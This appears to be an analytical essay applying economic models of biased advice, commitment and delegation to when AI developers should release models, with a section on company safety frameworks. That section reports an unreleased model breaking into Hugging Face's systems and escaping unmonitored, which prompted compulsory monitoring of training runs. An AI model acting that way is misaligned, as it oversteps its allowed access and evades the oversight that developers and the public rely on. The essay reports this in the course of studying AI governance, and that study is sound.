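Grenadier and colleagues show that this holds exactly when $\omega$ is at most $\omega^*$, the value at which the two sides are equal. A larger $\omega$ would make the ranges narrower and the advice more precise, but she would then respond to "release" by waiting.

There is also a lower limit on $\omega$. If the ranges are too broad, the advice isn't worth waiting for, and she releases before the adviser has said anything useful.

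### A worked case

This example uses the earlier parameters, $r = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $I = 1$, but with $b = +0.25$ and a lowest quality of 0. As before, $\beta \approx 2.089$. The principal's condition holds with equality at $\omega^* \approx 0.3385$, and the first two thresholds are about 2.87 and 8.47.

At quality 0.3385, the adviser is indifferent between releasing when the market reaches 2.87 and waiting until it reaches 8.47. Releasing at 2.87 gives the adviser $0.97 - 0.75 = 0.22$. Waiting until 8.47 gives it $2.87 - 0.75 = 2.12$, and multiplying by $\omega^\beta = 0.104$ makes that worth 0.22 as well when the market first reaches 2.87.

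The first effective "release" therefore tells the principal only that the quality is somewhere in the top two thirds of the range.

| Quality $\theta$ | Adviser's ideal threshold | Principal's ideal threshold | Threshold in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.67 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.35 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.33 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.12 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.5 |

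In the top row, the adviser wants early release and the project is as good as possible, yet release comes later than either the adviser or the principal would like. The adviser can't prove that its project is the best, and if the principal released at 1.9 based on that claim alone, advisers with much worse projects would make the same claim. The principal releases a project of quality 0.35 when it is barely worth its cost, but delays one of quality 0.33 until the market has nearly tripled.

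An adviser's bias toward early release doesn't make release early on average, because the principal corrects for it. In an earlier, 2015 version of the paper, Grenadier and colleagues describe the timing as "either unbiased or delayed", given what the principal knows when she releases. They also predict that the adviser's private information will explain less of the variation in timing when the adviser favors acting early, as with product launches, than when it favors acting late, as with plant closures.

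### Why repetition adds nothing

Suppose instead that the adviser sends only one report, at the start. The principal then waits for the best threshold given that report. The adviser's indifference condition is the same as before, but the principal's condition is now an equality, because she has no reason to release later than the best threshold for the reported range. Only $\omega^*$ satisfies both conditions.

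This is Proposition 3 of the paper. With an early bias, the $\omega^*$ equilibrium is the only informative stationary equilibrium shared by repeated and single reports, and it is the best one for the principal under repeated reports. She can therefore learn as much by asking once as by asking repeatedly. With a late bias, no informative stationary equilibrium is shared, because those under repeated reports all rely on her hearing the truth too late to act on it at the best time. That can't happen if she hears everything at the start.

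When the adviser is biased toward early release, repeated reports create further equilibria, but all of them are worse for the decision-maker. In the worked case, $\omega$ can be anything from about 0.17 to 0.34. At $\omega = 0.25$, the first release comes at a threshold of 3.6, although 3.1 would be best for a project of average quality in the reported range. Her expected payoff falls from 92% to 86% of what she would get if she knew the quality. At $\omega = 0.17$, the first release comes at 5.0, and she gets 73%, the same as with no advice.

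Before it learns the quality, the adviser also expects to do best under $\omega^*$. But an adviser that already knows the quality is 0.25 prefers the equilibrium with $\omega = 0.17$, where release comes at 5.0, to waiting until 8.5. There is therefore less reason to expect the best equilibrium here than with a late bias, where the adviser preferred the same equilibrium at every quality.

Under Proposition 3, repetition does not help an early-leaning adviser, but the result covers only stationary equilibria without randomization, with quality uniformly distributed from a minimum of 0. It also assumes that the adviser knows the quality from the start and that the principal gets no news of her own. An adviser that is still learning may well have new information to report later.

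### The running example again

Proposition 3 doesn't cover the running example, because the right date has a fixed range from 1 to 2 and the problem doesn't keep the same form as time passes. But a short argument gives the same result if neither side randomizes.

The adviser can always imitate an adviser with a different right date. So if the release date rose smoothly with the right date over some stretch, it would have to equal the adviser's preferred date there. But the principal would then know the right date an eighth of a year ahead and would wait for it. Right dates must therefore be grouped into intervals, each with a single release date. That release date can't come before the middle of its interval, because the principal would rather wait until then.

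With a single report, the principal released exactly at the middle of each interval, which made each interval $4d$ shorter than the one before it. Now she may also release later than the middle, so the adviser's indifference at a boundary $x$ between intervals of lengths $\ell$ and $\ell'$ requires only that

$$x - d \ge x + \frac{\ell' - \ell}{4}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \ell' \le \ell - 4d.$$

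At $d = 1/8$ this again allows at most two intervals. The first must last at least nine months, and the principal's loss is smallest when it lasts exactly nine. That is the single-report equilibrium, which has its line at 1.75 and a loss of 0.0365.

When the adviser is biased toward early release, the expected loss stays at 0.0521 even with repeated reports. With a late bias of the same size, repeated reports cut the loss to 0.0130, about a quarter as much.

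For a dangerous capability, the comparison is worse than these figures suggest, because the more the principal fears early release, the less she can learn from an early-leaning adviser. With that adviser, she releases too early half the time, by as much as four and a half months. If she dreads this, she will wait longer after hearing "release", which makes the adviser harder to believe. Suppose a premature release hurts her four times as much as an equally late one, while the adviser's losses stay the same. With a single report, she then releases two thirds of the way through the interval she hears, and the boundary moves from 1.75 to about 1.92. The earlier report now covers eleven of the twelve months, so she learns almost nothing from it. With a late-leaning adviser, the same change puts the boundary at about 1.42, which splits the year fairly evenly.

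### What the direction of the bias costs

Grenadier and colleagues state in the 2015 version that, for biases of equal size, the principal is better off with an adviser who prefers to release late than with one who prefers to release early. Their formulas give the size of the difference. The table gives her expected payoff as a share of what she would get if she knew the quality, using the same market parameters and a lowest quality of 0. Without advice, she gets 72.6%.

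| Bias as a share of cost | $\omega^*$ with early bias | Payoff with early bias | Payoff with late bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| 25% | 0.34 | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 84.3% | 87.6% |

The losses from early and late biases differ most, in relative terms, when the bias is small. At a bias of 5%, she loses 1.8% of the full-information payoff if the bias is early and only about 0.3% if it is late. At 50% the two losses are much closer, because an adviser with a large late bias gives even accurate advice very late. Once an early bias reaches the whole cost of release, the adviser wants to release immediately whatever the system's quality, so the advice gives her no information.

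Grenadier and colleagues find that an early-leaning adviser reveals less when the market is more volatile, when it grows faster, or when both sides discount the future less. In each case the option to wait is worth more, so the principal is more tempted to delay after hearing "release". The effect of volatility is modest at these parameters, where doubling it from 20% to 40% lowers $\omega^*$ from 0.34 to 0.31.

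### What to infer from "ready now"

Suppose a developer has told its regulator every month for half a year that a model is ready. If the developer knew the right date from the start and wanted an earlier one, it would have sent the same six reports whether or not the model was ready, so the reports should not change the regulator's odds. A regulator that started from even odds and treated each report as an independent test that is right 70% of the time would instead reach odds of about 160 to 1 in favour of readiness.

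In the equilibria above, the adviser's answer matters only when the market first reaches one of the release thresholds. In their appendix, Grenadier and colleagues assume that the principal keeps her beliefs unchanged if the adviser says something it would never say at that point in equilibrium, so a premature "release" has no effect. In the running example, the answer matters only at 1.375, when "release" means the right date is before 1.75 and "wait" means it is after.

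As with a single report, the adviser's answer is more precise when it goes against their leaning, which here means saying "wait". If a developer eager to launch asks for more time when its regulator is about to approve, the regulator can take the request seriously, but if the developer says it is ready, the regulator learns only that the right date is not very late.

The principal would not get finer information by acting on more of the adviser's answers. Suppose she also tries to act on what it says at 1.2. She will release then only if she believes that the right dates for which the adviser says "release" average no more than 1.2, so they can range from 1 to 1.4 at most. When the right date is just above 1.4, the adviser wants release at about 1.275. If it says "wait" at 1.2, she will infer that the right date is above 1.4 and release no earlier than that. Release at 1.2 is closer to what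 the adviser wants, so it says "release" in this case too. That raises the average above 1.2, and she is no longer willing to act on the answer. Weekly meetings would have the same problem, and a rule that fixes an earliest release date can help her more than extra meetings.

### Where more conversation does help

In these models, only the adviser sends messages, and neither side randomizes. Without those restrictions, longer conversations can sometimes beat a single report, at least for decisions where timing plays no special role. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, describes a scheme by Krishna and Morgan in which the expert and the decision maker first exchange messages simultaneously. These messages determine whether both treat the meeting as a success or a failure, and the expert may then send another message. Because the decision maker's message is random, the expert can't be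 sure which way the meeting will go. If the two sides' interests aren't too far apart, the scheme can leave both better off in expectation than any equilibrium of the single-report game.

A neutral mediator can sometimes do the same job. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) find that the best mediator passes on only part of what the expert reports and adds noise to it. Direct talk does as well as mediation only when the conflict of interest is low. Neither result covers a decision maker who can always wait a little longer after hearing the answer, so these approaches are worth trying with an adviser who wants to release early, but they may not work.

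Repetition also has a different effect when each round brings a new decision, because a regulator that assesses successive models from the same developer can reward candour about one by how it treats the next. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an expert who advises on a sequence of fresh problems. They find that some equilibrium gives the decision maker her best possible payoff, but that neither this payoff nor any outcome close to it survives if the two sides can renegotiate along the way. The efficient outcomes that survive are compromises, and in some of them the expert tells the truth but the decision maker deliberately doesn't make full use of it. This could mean that a regulator accepts a somewhat earlier release than it would like in return for an eager developer's honest reports about the next model.

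## Rules fixed in advance and handing over the decision

An adviser that wants to release early holds back what it knows because the principal would use a precise answer to wait longer. This problem would go away if the principal could commit to a rule before the adviser spoke, and the adviser trusted her to keep it. For example, she might promise to release whenever the adviser says so, but not before a certain date.

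### Letting the adviser choose within limits

A rule turns each possible report into a release date. If the principal can't pay or fine the adviser, the adviser will simply send whichever report leads to the date it likes best. She might as well publish the list of possible dates and let the adviser pick one, so designing the rule means choosing which dates go on the list. (This leaves aside rules that pick the date partly at random, as Grenadier and colleagues also do.)

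Removing dates from the middle of the list never helps her in the running example. Suppose she allows two dates a distance $g$ apart and nothing between them. An adviser whose ideal date falls in the gap chooses the nearer of the two. This moves release earlier in half of these cases and later in the other half, so the average bias stays the same, but the added variance raises her expected loss from $d^2$ to $d^2 + g^2/12$. The list should therefore be an unbroken interval, which economists call *interval delegation*, and she only has to decide where it starts and ends.

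With an early-leaning adviser, only the start matters. Let $e$ be the earliest date she allows. If the right date is before $e + d$, the adviser releases at $e$. Otherwise it releases at its own ideal, which is $d$ too soon for her. Her expected loss is

$$\int_1^{e+d} (e-\theta)^2\, d\theta + \int_{e+d}^{2} d^2\, d\theta,$$

and its derivative with respect to $e$ is $(e-1)^2 - d^2$. The loss falls until $e = 1 + d$ and rises after that, so at $d = 1/8$ the best earliest date is 1.125. Right dates from 1 to 1.25 then share that release date, which is their average.

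A late bias reverses this, giving a latest date of $2 - d = 1.875$ and no earliest date. The decision-maker's expected loss is $d^2 - \frac{4}{3}d^3$, or 0.0130, under either bias, the same as she gets from repeated reports under a late bias.

She doesn't need to know the direction of the bias. A late-leaning adviser never wants release before 1.125, and an early-leaning one never wants it after 1.875. If she allows any date between the two, only one of the limits can bind for a given adviser, and she loses 0.0130 with either. Misjudging the size of the bias also adds fairly little to her loss. If she sets the earliest date at 1.125 and the adviser's early bias is actually a quarter of a year, she loses 0.045, compared with 0.042 under the best limit for that bias.

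### How much commitment is worth

The table gives the principal's expected loss at $d = 1/8$ under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Late bias | Early bias |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| A single report | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Repeated reports | 0.0130 | 0.0365 (if neither side randomizes) |
| Full delegation | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Delegation within the best limit | 0.0130 | 0.0130 |

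Commitment gains her nothing against a late bias, but against an early bias it cuts her typical miss from ten weeks to six.

Full delegation means that the adviser picks any date it likes, so she always loses $d^2$. It may seem odd that this beats listening to the adviser and then deciding for herself. But a single report with $N$ possible answers gives an expected loss of

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{d^2(N^2-1)}{3},$$

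and with two or more answers the second term alone is at least $d^2$. So full delegation wins whenever the report carries any information. When the report carries none, she compares $d^2$ with the 1/12 she loses by guessing, and delegation is still better as long as $d$ is below $\sqrt{1/12} \approx 0.289$, or about fifteen weeks. Fifteen weeks is also her typical miss without advice, so in this example she should hand over the decision whenever the adviser's bias is smaller than her own typical error.

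In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein showed that, for decisions where timing plays no special role, handing the decision to an adviser works better than keeping it and listening to their advice, as long as the adviser's bias is not too large. Grenadier and colleagues find that this holds for timing decisions only when the adviser is biased toward acting early. If the adviser is biased toward acting late, even slightly, a principal who keeps her authority and keeps listening does at least as well as one who gives it away.

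A principal who especially fears early release should set a later earliest allowed release date. If a premature release hurts her four times as much as an equally late one, the best such date for an adviser who leans early moves from 1.125 to 1.25. Her expected loss is then about 0.047, compared with 0.063 under full delegation and 0.114 with a single report.

### The best rule in the option model

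Lemma 1 of Grenadier and colleagues gives the best rule when the right moment also depends on the market. Recall that $b$ is the adviser's bias, positive if it is early, and that quality $\theta$ runs from $\underline\theta$ to 1. If the bias is at least $\frac{1-\underline\theta}{1+\underline\theta}I$ in either direction, the principal should ignore the adviser and release at the best threshold for a project of average quality. For a smaller late bias, the best rule is the schedule that repeated assessments already achieve. For a smaller early bias, the best release threshold is

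$$\hat X(\theta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\beta}{\beta-1}\cdot\dfrac{I-b}{\theta} & \text{if } \theta < \dfrac{I-b}{I+b}, \\[3mm] \dfrac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,(I+b) & \text{if } \theta \ge \dfrac{I-b}{I+b}. \end{cases}$$

The second line sets a floor on the threshold. In the worked case with $b = 0.25$ and $I = 1$, the floor is about 2.4 and binds for every quality above 0.6. It is the threshold the principal would choose for a project of quality 0.8, the average in that range. Below 0.6 the adviser decides freely. A project of quality 0.35 now goes ahead at 4.1 and one of quality 0.33 at 4.4, whereas with talk alone they went ahead at 2.9 and 8.5.

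The next table gives the principal's expected payoff with an early-leaning adviser as a share of what she would get if she knew the quality. The market parameters are the same as before, and the lowest quality is 0.

| Bias as a share of cost | Talk | Full delegation | Delegation above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| 25% | 91.5% | 87.1% | 95.5% |
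| 50% | 84.3% | −19% | 87.6% |

Full delegation is much riskier here than in the running example. It beats talk only while the adviser's bias is below about 20% of the project's cost. When the bias is 50% of the cost, the adviser releases when the project is worth slightly less than it costs, so the principal loses on every release.

The last column is also her payoff from a late-leaning adviser with the same size of bias. By the formulas, both payoffs equal $(1+|b|/I)^{-\beta}(1+\beta|b|/I)$ as a share of the full-information payoff. So in this case, the direction of the bias makes no difference to her if she can commit, and an early bias leaves her worse off than a late one only when she can't.

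### Handing over at a set time

She can carry out the best rule by choosing when the adviser controls the decision, without writing a schedule of reports and dates. With an early-leaning adviser, she keeps the decision until 1.125 and then hands it over. An adviser whose right date is before 1.25 then releases the system at once, and any other waits for its own ideal date. With a late-leaning adviser, she hands over the decision at the start and takes it back at 1.875. Grenadier and colleagues call this time-contingent delegation and show that some version of it always carries out the best rule in the option model, where a level of $X$ replaces the date.

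The principal can easily refuse an early release. Before 1.125 she has learned nothing, so the average right date is still 1.5 and she doesn't want to release anyway. Keeping her promise is harder after the handover. If the adviser moves to release at 1.4, she knows that the right date is 1.525 and would like to delay the release by another six and a half weeks. She has promised to let it go ahead even though she knows it is premature, and she faces this every time except when the earliest date binds. Once the adviser expects her to step in, it will start to exaggerate again.

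The decision-maker needs no such promise when the adviser prefers to act later than she does. Guo (2016), whom Grenadier and colleagues cite, found a similar asymmetry for an adviser who is still learning.

### What breaks a commitment

The principal may resist overruling the adviser if she expects to need its cooperation again. Suppose she faces a series of similar releases, each of which matters a fixed fraction as much as the one before, and the adviser never trusts the rule again once she breaks it. Overruling the adviser gains her at most 0.0156 today, but she loses 0.0234 on each later release, the difference between a single report and delegation within the limit. She will keep to the rule as long as each release matters at least 40% as much as the previous one. A company that expects one release to decide its future has much less reason to keep to the rule.

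News from outside can also make a fixed rule work badly. A fixed earliest date may hold back a system whose flaws someone else has just repaired, and a fixed latest date may force deployment just after an outside researcher has found a new flaw. The rules above look so good partly because, in those models, only the adviser learns anything.

Grenadier and colleagues relax this for an adviser that prefers a later release than the principal does. In their Proposition 5, the principal has a constant probability per unit of time of learning the system's quality on her own. If she learns it, she can release at her own ideal threshold. The adviser also speaks sooner than it otherwise would, because waiting for its preferred date is less attractive when she might learn the quality and release before then. A principal who had committed to ignoring outside news would lose both benefits.

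### Committing only some of the time

Even a rule that nobody breaks can fail if the adviser doesn't cooperate. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies a principal who judges a rule by the worst equilibrium it allows. Full commitment then guarantees her no more than she could get without communication, because the adviser can always choose uninformative messages and a principal who follows a fixed plan cannot respond to them.

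Iakovlev's remedy is a plan that binds the principal only with some probability. Otherwise, she does what looks best to her after the adviser's message. His simplest example has two possible states, which for a release could be "ready" and "flawed". The adviser wants the system released in both cases and can send "green" or "amber". Half the time, the principal must follow a fixed rule, which is to release after green and hold after amber. The other half of the time, she decides.

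The adviser will use both messages only if they are equally likely to get the system released. The rule favours green as strongly as possible, so the principal's own decisions have to favour amber just as strongly. They do so only if she is certain that amber means "ready" and green means "flawed". So in any equilibrium where the adviser uses both messages, they reveal the truth perfectly. This is surprising, because an adviser that wants release whatever the tests show could reveal nothing through ordinary cheap talk.

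In this crude version, the fixed rule is wrong every time it applies. Iakovlev therefore looks for better plans and finds that the best one needs only a yes-or-no question and leaves the decision to the rule except in rare cases, when the principal steps in. When there are only two states, this plan guarantees her the most she could get with full commitment.

The result doesn't apply directly to the running example, where the adviser's ideal date depends on the truth. It also assumes away the equilibrium in which the adviser always sends the same message, and Iakovlev concedes that no mechanism of this kind can remove that equilibrium. I would be surprised if a regulator adopted a rule that rewards the worse-sounding report, but the general idea seems usable. A developer that knows a fixed checklist will decide every case can fill it in without thinking about what a reader would infer. Occasional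 unscheduled reviews by someone with real discretion would give the developer a reason to think about it.

### Quotas for an adviser of unknown bias

The window from 1.125 to 1.875 worked for either direction of bias, but setting its limits still required a rough idea of the bias's size. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, assume the decision maker knows much less. The adviser shares her aims but also has an extra preference for certain decisions, and she doesn't know the strength or direction of that preference. She also doesn't know which tests the adviser can run. She commits to a rule, and the adviser then chooses a test and commits to reporting its result.

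They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the decision-maker gets and what she could have got if she had known the adviser's preferences and tests. The best rule by this measure is always a quota, which fixes in advance how often she takes each decision and uses the evidence only to choose which cases get which decision. In one of their examples, a chief executive dismisses 10% of each division whatever the evaluations show, so a manager who wants a large division gains nothing by running a lenient evaluation.

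Suppose that 60% of a developer's models are ready for release and the developer wants to release all of them. If the regulator does whatever looks best after each test, the developer will run an uninformative test, and the regulator will release everything and be right 60% of the time. If she instead commits to releasing exactly 60% of the models, the developer can't increase the number of releases, so it might as well run the test that sorts the models best. With a perfect test, she is always right. But if no useful test exists, the quota forces her to pick 60% of the models at random, and she is right only 52% of the time.

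A quota could be very harmful when models may have dangerous capabilities, since it requires some releases even in a year when every model is unsafe. The result also assumes that the adviser shares the regulator's aims apart from its bias, and that it honestly reports whatever its chosen test finds.

### Company safety frameworks as commitments

Since 2023, AI developers have published rules for themselves, usually called safety frameworks. Seen from outside the company, the public or a regulator is the principal, and the company is an adviser that probably favors early release because it earns money from releases. A pledge not to deploy an AI model without certain safeguards works like an earliest release date, stated as a condition. Once the company meets the condition, it chooses when to release. The company also writes the condition, judges whether it has met it, and can change it, whereas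 in the theoretical models the principal sets the limit.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Later versions kept this commitment until February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic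 adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In the model, a rival's release can change the right date to deploy. Holding back an AI system prevents less harm when a similar one is already available, so an unconditional limit would sometimes require a delay that even the public wouldn't want. This is a serious argument for making the limit conditional, but a weaker one for letting the company judge whether the condition is met.

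The new policy does contain conditional commitments, which apply if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all close competitors have strong protections, it will delay until it can match them. These commitments apply mainly when delay would put the company at relatively little disadvantage, which makes them easier to keep but less useful to outsiders. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, so outsiders can check the first commitment only as well as they can check that judgement.

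The policy also sets safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments" and will publicly grade itself against. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

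Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, was the fifth version in under five months. It keeps the wording about unilateral commitment but redefines some thresholds. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, it was either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to automation.

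Revisions like this can be reasonable. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and act autonomously, after concluding that these abilities did not require the stronger protections it had attached to them. But a company that only wanted to release sooner could give the same explanation, and it is hard for outsiders to tell that motive from a real change of view.

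OpenAI's framework went through a similar change. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, and that its April 2025 revision could allow it to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it. The Decoder noted a condition that overall risk must not increase. However, if every developer adopted such a clause, a single careless release could loosen everyone's limits, which is close to the outcome Anthropic fears.

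In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the urgency. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. The old framework mainly governed which models OpenAI could release, but this model caused harm before any release.

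eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argued that the bigger test would be whether OpenAI turned these emergency measures into permanent requirements. By November it had done so in part. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to the public. This commits OpenAI to a procedure but leaves the standard to its own judgement. It writes that its safety advisers and a board committee "may" review the decisions.

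Both companies have nevertheless delayed work when no outside rule forced them to. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but describes voluntary steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". One is a delay of at least six weeks before Anthropic trains its next model, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). These delays show that a company can slow down voluntarily, even at some disadvantage to itself. But a regulator can't infer from them what a company will do next time, because each company chose when its delay began and can choose when it ends.

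Critics doubt that voluntary restraint is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate" and objects that the company pushes others to race when it races to the front to lead on safety.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The company cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone in September as a reason for shared standards. An enforced rule would deal with this collective action problem, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves enforcement open. The main metric would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI computes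 its published figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Unless that changes, a common limit would still depend on each developer's own report of how close it is to the limit.

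## When the adviser is still learning

So far the adviser has known the right date, or the quality of the system, from the start. A testing team usually begins knowing little more than the chief executive and learns more as its tests run. The two sides may agree completely about what to do with a system they know to be safe, or know to be flawed, and still disagree about how long to keep testing.

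*Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) models this kind of disagreement. A system is either ready or flawed, and both sides initially think it is ready with probability $p_0$. If it is ready, conclusive good news arrives at rate $\lambda_1$, meaning with probability $\lambda_1\,dt$ in a short interval $dt$. If it is flawed, conclusive bad news arrives at rate $\lambda_0$. Only the adviser sees the news, and it can claim anything. Each side loses 1 if a flawed system is released. If a ready one is released, the principal gains $V$ and the adviser gains $W$, so $V$ and $W$ are their gain-loss ratios. Both sides discount the future at rate $r$.

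The adviser has a higher ratio, so it is more willing to gamble. This could reflect revenue or reputation. *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024) finds that an agent who wants to look like a good learner invests too early when the project has a large downside.

Without news, each side compares two options. Releasing now pays the adviser $pW - (1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability that the system is ready. Waiting for good news, and never releasing without it, pays $pW\lambda_1/(\lambda_1 + r)$. The first is better when

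$$\frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{\lambda_1 + r}{rW},$$

and the principal's condition is the same with $V$ in place of $W$.

Suppose time is measured in months, with $r = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 0.3$, $\lambda_0 = 0.1$, $p_0 = 0.6$, $W = 4$ and $V = 2$. The discount rate is steep because, as before, it includes the chance that a rival releases first. Immediate release is worth 2.0 to the adviser and waiting for good news is worth 1.8, so it wants to release now. For the principal, release is worth 0.8 and waiting 0.9, so she wants to wait. The adviser prefers immediate release if $p$ is at least 0.50, while the principal prefers it only if $p$ is at least 0.67.

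### Why release has to lag behind the claim

If the principal promises to release as soon as the adviser reports good news, the adviser will report it on the first day, whether or not it has any, because its payoff is then 2.0 instead of 1.8. The principal's payoff is 0.8, the same as if nobody had run any tests.

She can prevent this by delaying release after the adviser claims good news. Let $\tau(t)$ be the release date if the adviser makes this claim at time $t$. A long delay makes a false claim less attractive, but it also holds back systems that are ready, so she wants the shortest delay that keeps the adviser honest.

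How short it can be depends on what the adviser believes while it hears nothing. In this example good news comes faster than bad, so silence is discouraging, and the adviser's belief falls according to

$$\frac{dp_t}{dt} = -(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)\,p_t(1-p_t).$$

Eventually the adviser becomes pessimistic enough to want to wait for good news as well. This happens at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{rW}{\lambda_1 + r}\right),$$

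which is $5\ln 1.5$, or about 2.03 months. From then on the two sides want the same thing whatever news arrives, and the principal can act on a claim at once.

Before $t^*$, an adviser with no news has to be indifferent between claiming good news now and holding out a moment longer before making the same false claim. Escobar and Zhang show that this requires

$$(1-p_t)\,\lambda_0 = r\,\tau'(t)\,\bigl[p_t W - (1-p_t)\bigr].$$

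The left side is the benefit of holding out, which is the chance that bad news arrives and saves the adviser a loss of 1. The right side is the loss from holding out, which depends on how much a later claim delays the release. At the start of the example, holding out for a month has roughly a 4% chance of revealing a flaw, so it is worth about 0.04. If the release were delayed by a month, the adviser would lose about 10% of 2.0, or 0.2. The adviser will therefore hold out only if doing so for a month delays the release by no more than a fifth of a month.

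So the delay has to shrink as time passes. If it stayed the same, each month of silence would postpone release by a whole month, and the adviser would prefer to lie. Working backwards from $\tau(t^*) = t^*$ gives the full schedule.

| Adviser claims good news at (months) | Its belief just before the news | Delay before release | Release at (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.61 |
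| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.86 |
| 2.03 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.03 |

Escobar and Zhang point out that the principal can run this as delegation within limits. The adviser may book a release date at any time, subject to a minimum notice period. That period starts at six and a half weeks, falls to about three weeks after one month, and is zero after two months.

Under this rule the principal never releases a flawed system, and her expected payoff is 0.86. She would get 0.90 if she saw the news herself, so the rule gives her about 60% of what she could gain from waiting.

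### Sitting on a system that everyone knows is ready

The schedule is hard for her to keep. If the adviser reports good news in the first week, she knows the report is true, and both sides would like to release immediately, but she still has to hold the system back for more than a month. If advisers expect her to give in, they will all claim good news in the first week, and she will learn nothing from the claim.

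A principal who can't keep such a promise can instead ignore every claim for the first two months and start listening at $t^*$, when the adviser no longer has a reason to lie. This needs no commitment, because the two sides are in a babbling equilibrium until $t^*$. In the example it gives her 0.85, and being able to commit would add only about 0.01.

As with a single report, neither arrangement works unless the adviser's wishes depend on the truth. Here, that means the adviser must want to hold back a system it *knows* to be flawed. *Delegating Learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, notes that if the two sides still disagree once they know the truth, the principal cannot extract and use any of the adviser's private information. It also shows that payments would completely solve the problem of private learning.

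### Releasing despite silence

Escobar and Zhang find that the best rule sometimes includes a *deadline*, a date on which the principal releases the system even though the adviser has reported nothing.

A deadline helps because no one has to encourage the adviser to keep learning after it, so the delay can fall to zero by then and be shorter for every earlier claim. But as a result, she sometimes releases a flawed system. The best rule has either a deadline before $t^*$ or no deadline. By $t^*$ the adviser is willing to wait for good news without further incentive, so a later deadline would only add bad releases.

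In the worked case, any deadline is a mistake. A one-month deadline gives the principal 0.76, which is worse than releasing on the first day. With a deadline at $t^*$, she would reach it without having heard from the adviser about 65% of the time, and half of the systems in those cases would be flawed.

Deadlines start to help when the adviser is very keen to release and silence is weak evidence. Suppose bad news arrives at rate 0.25 instead of 0.1, the adviser's ratio is 20 and the principal's is 1.8. The adviser's belief now falls so slowly that $t^*$ is about 40 months away. Without a deadline, the principal would have to delay release by more than two years after good news on the first day, and her expected payoff would be 0.07. Releasing at once gives her 0.68, and the best deadline, at about five weeks, gives her 0.70.

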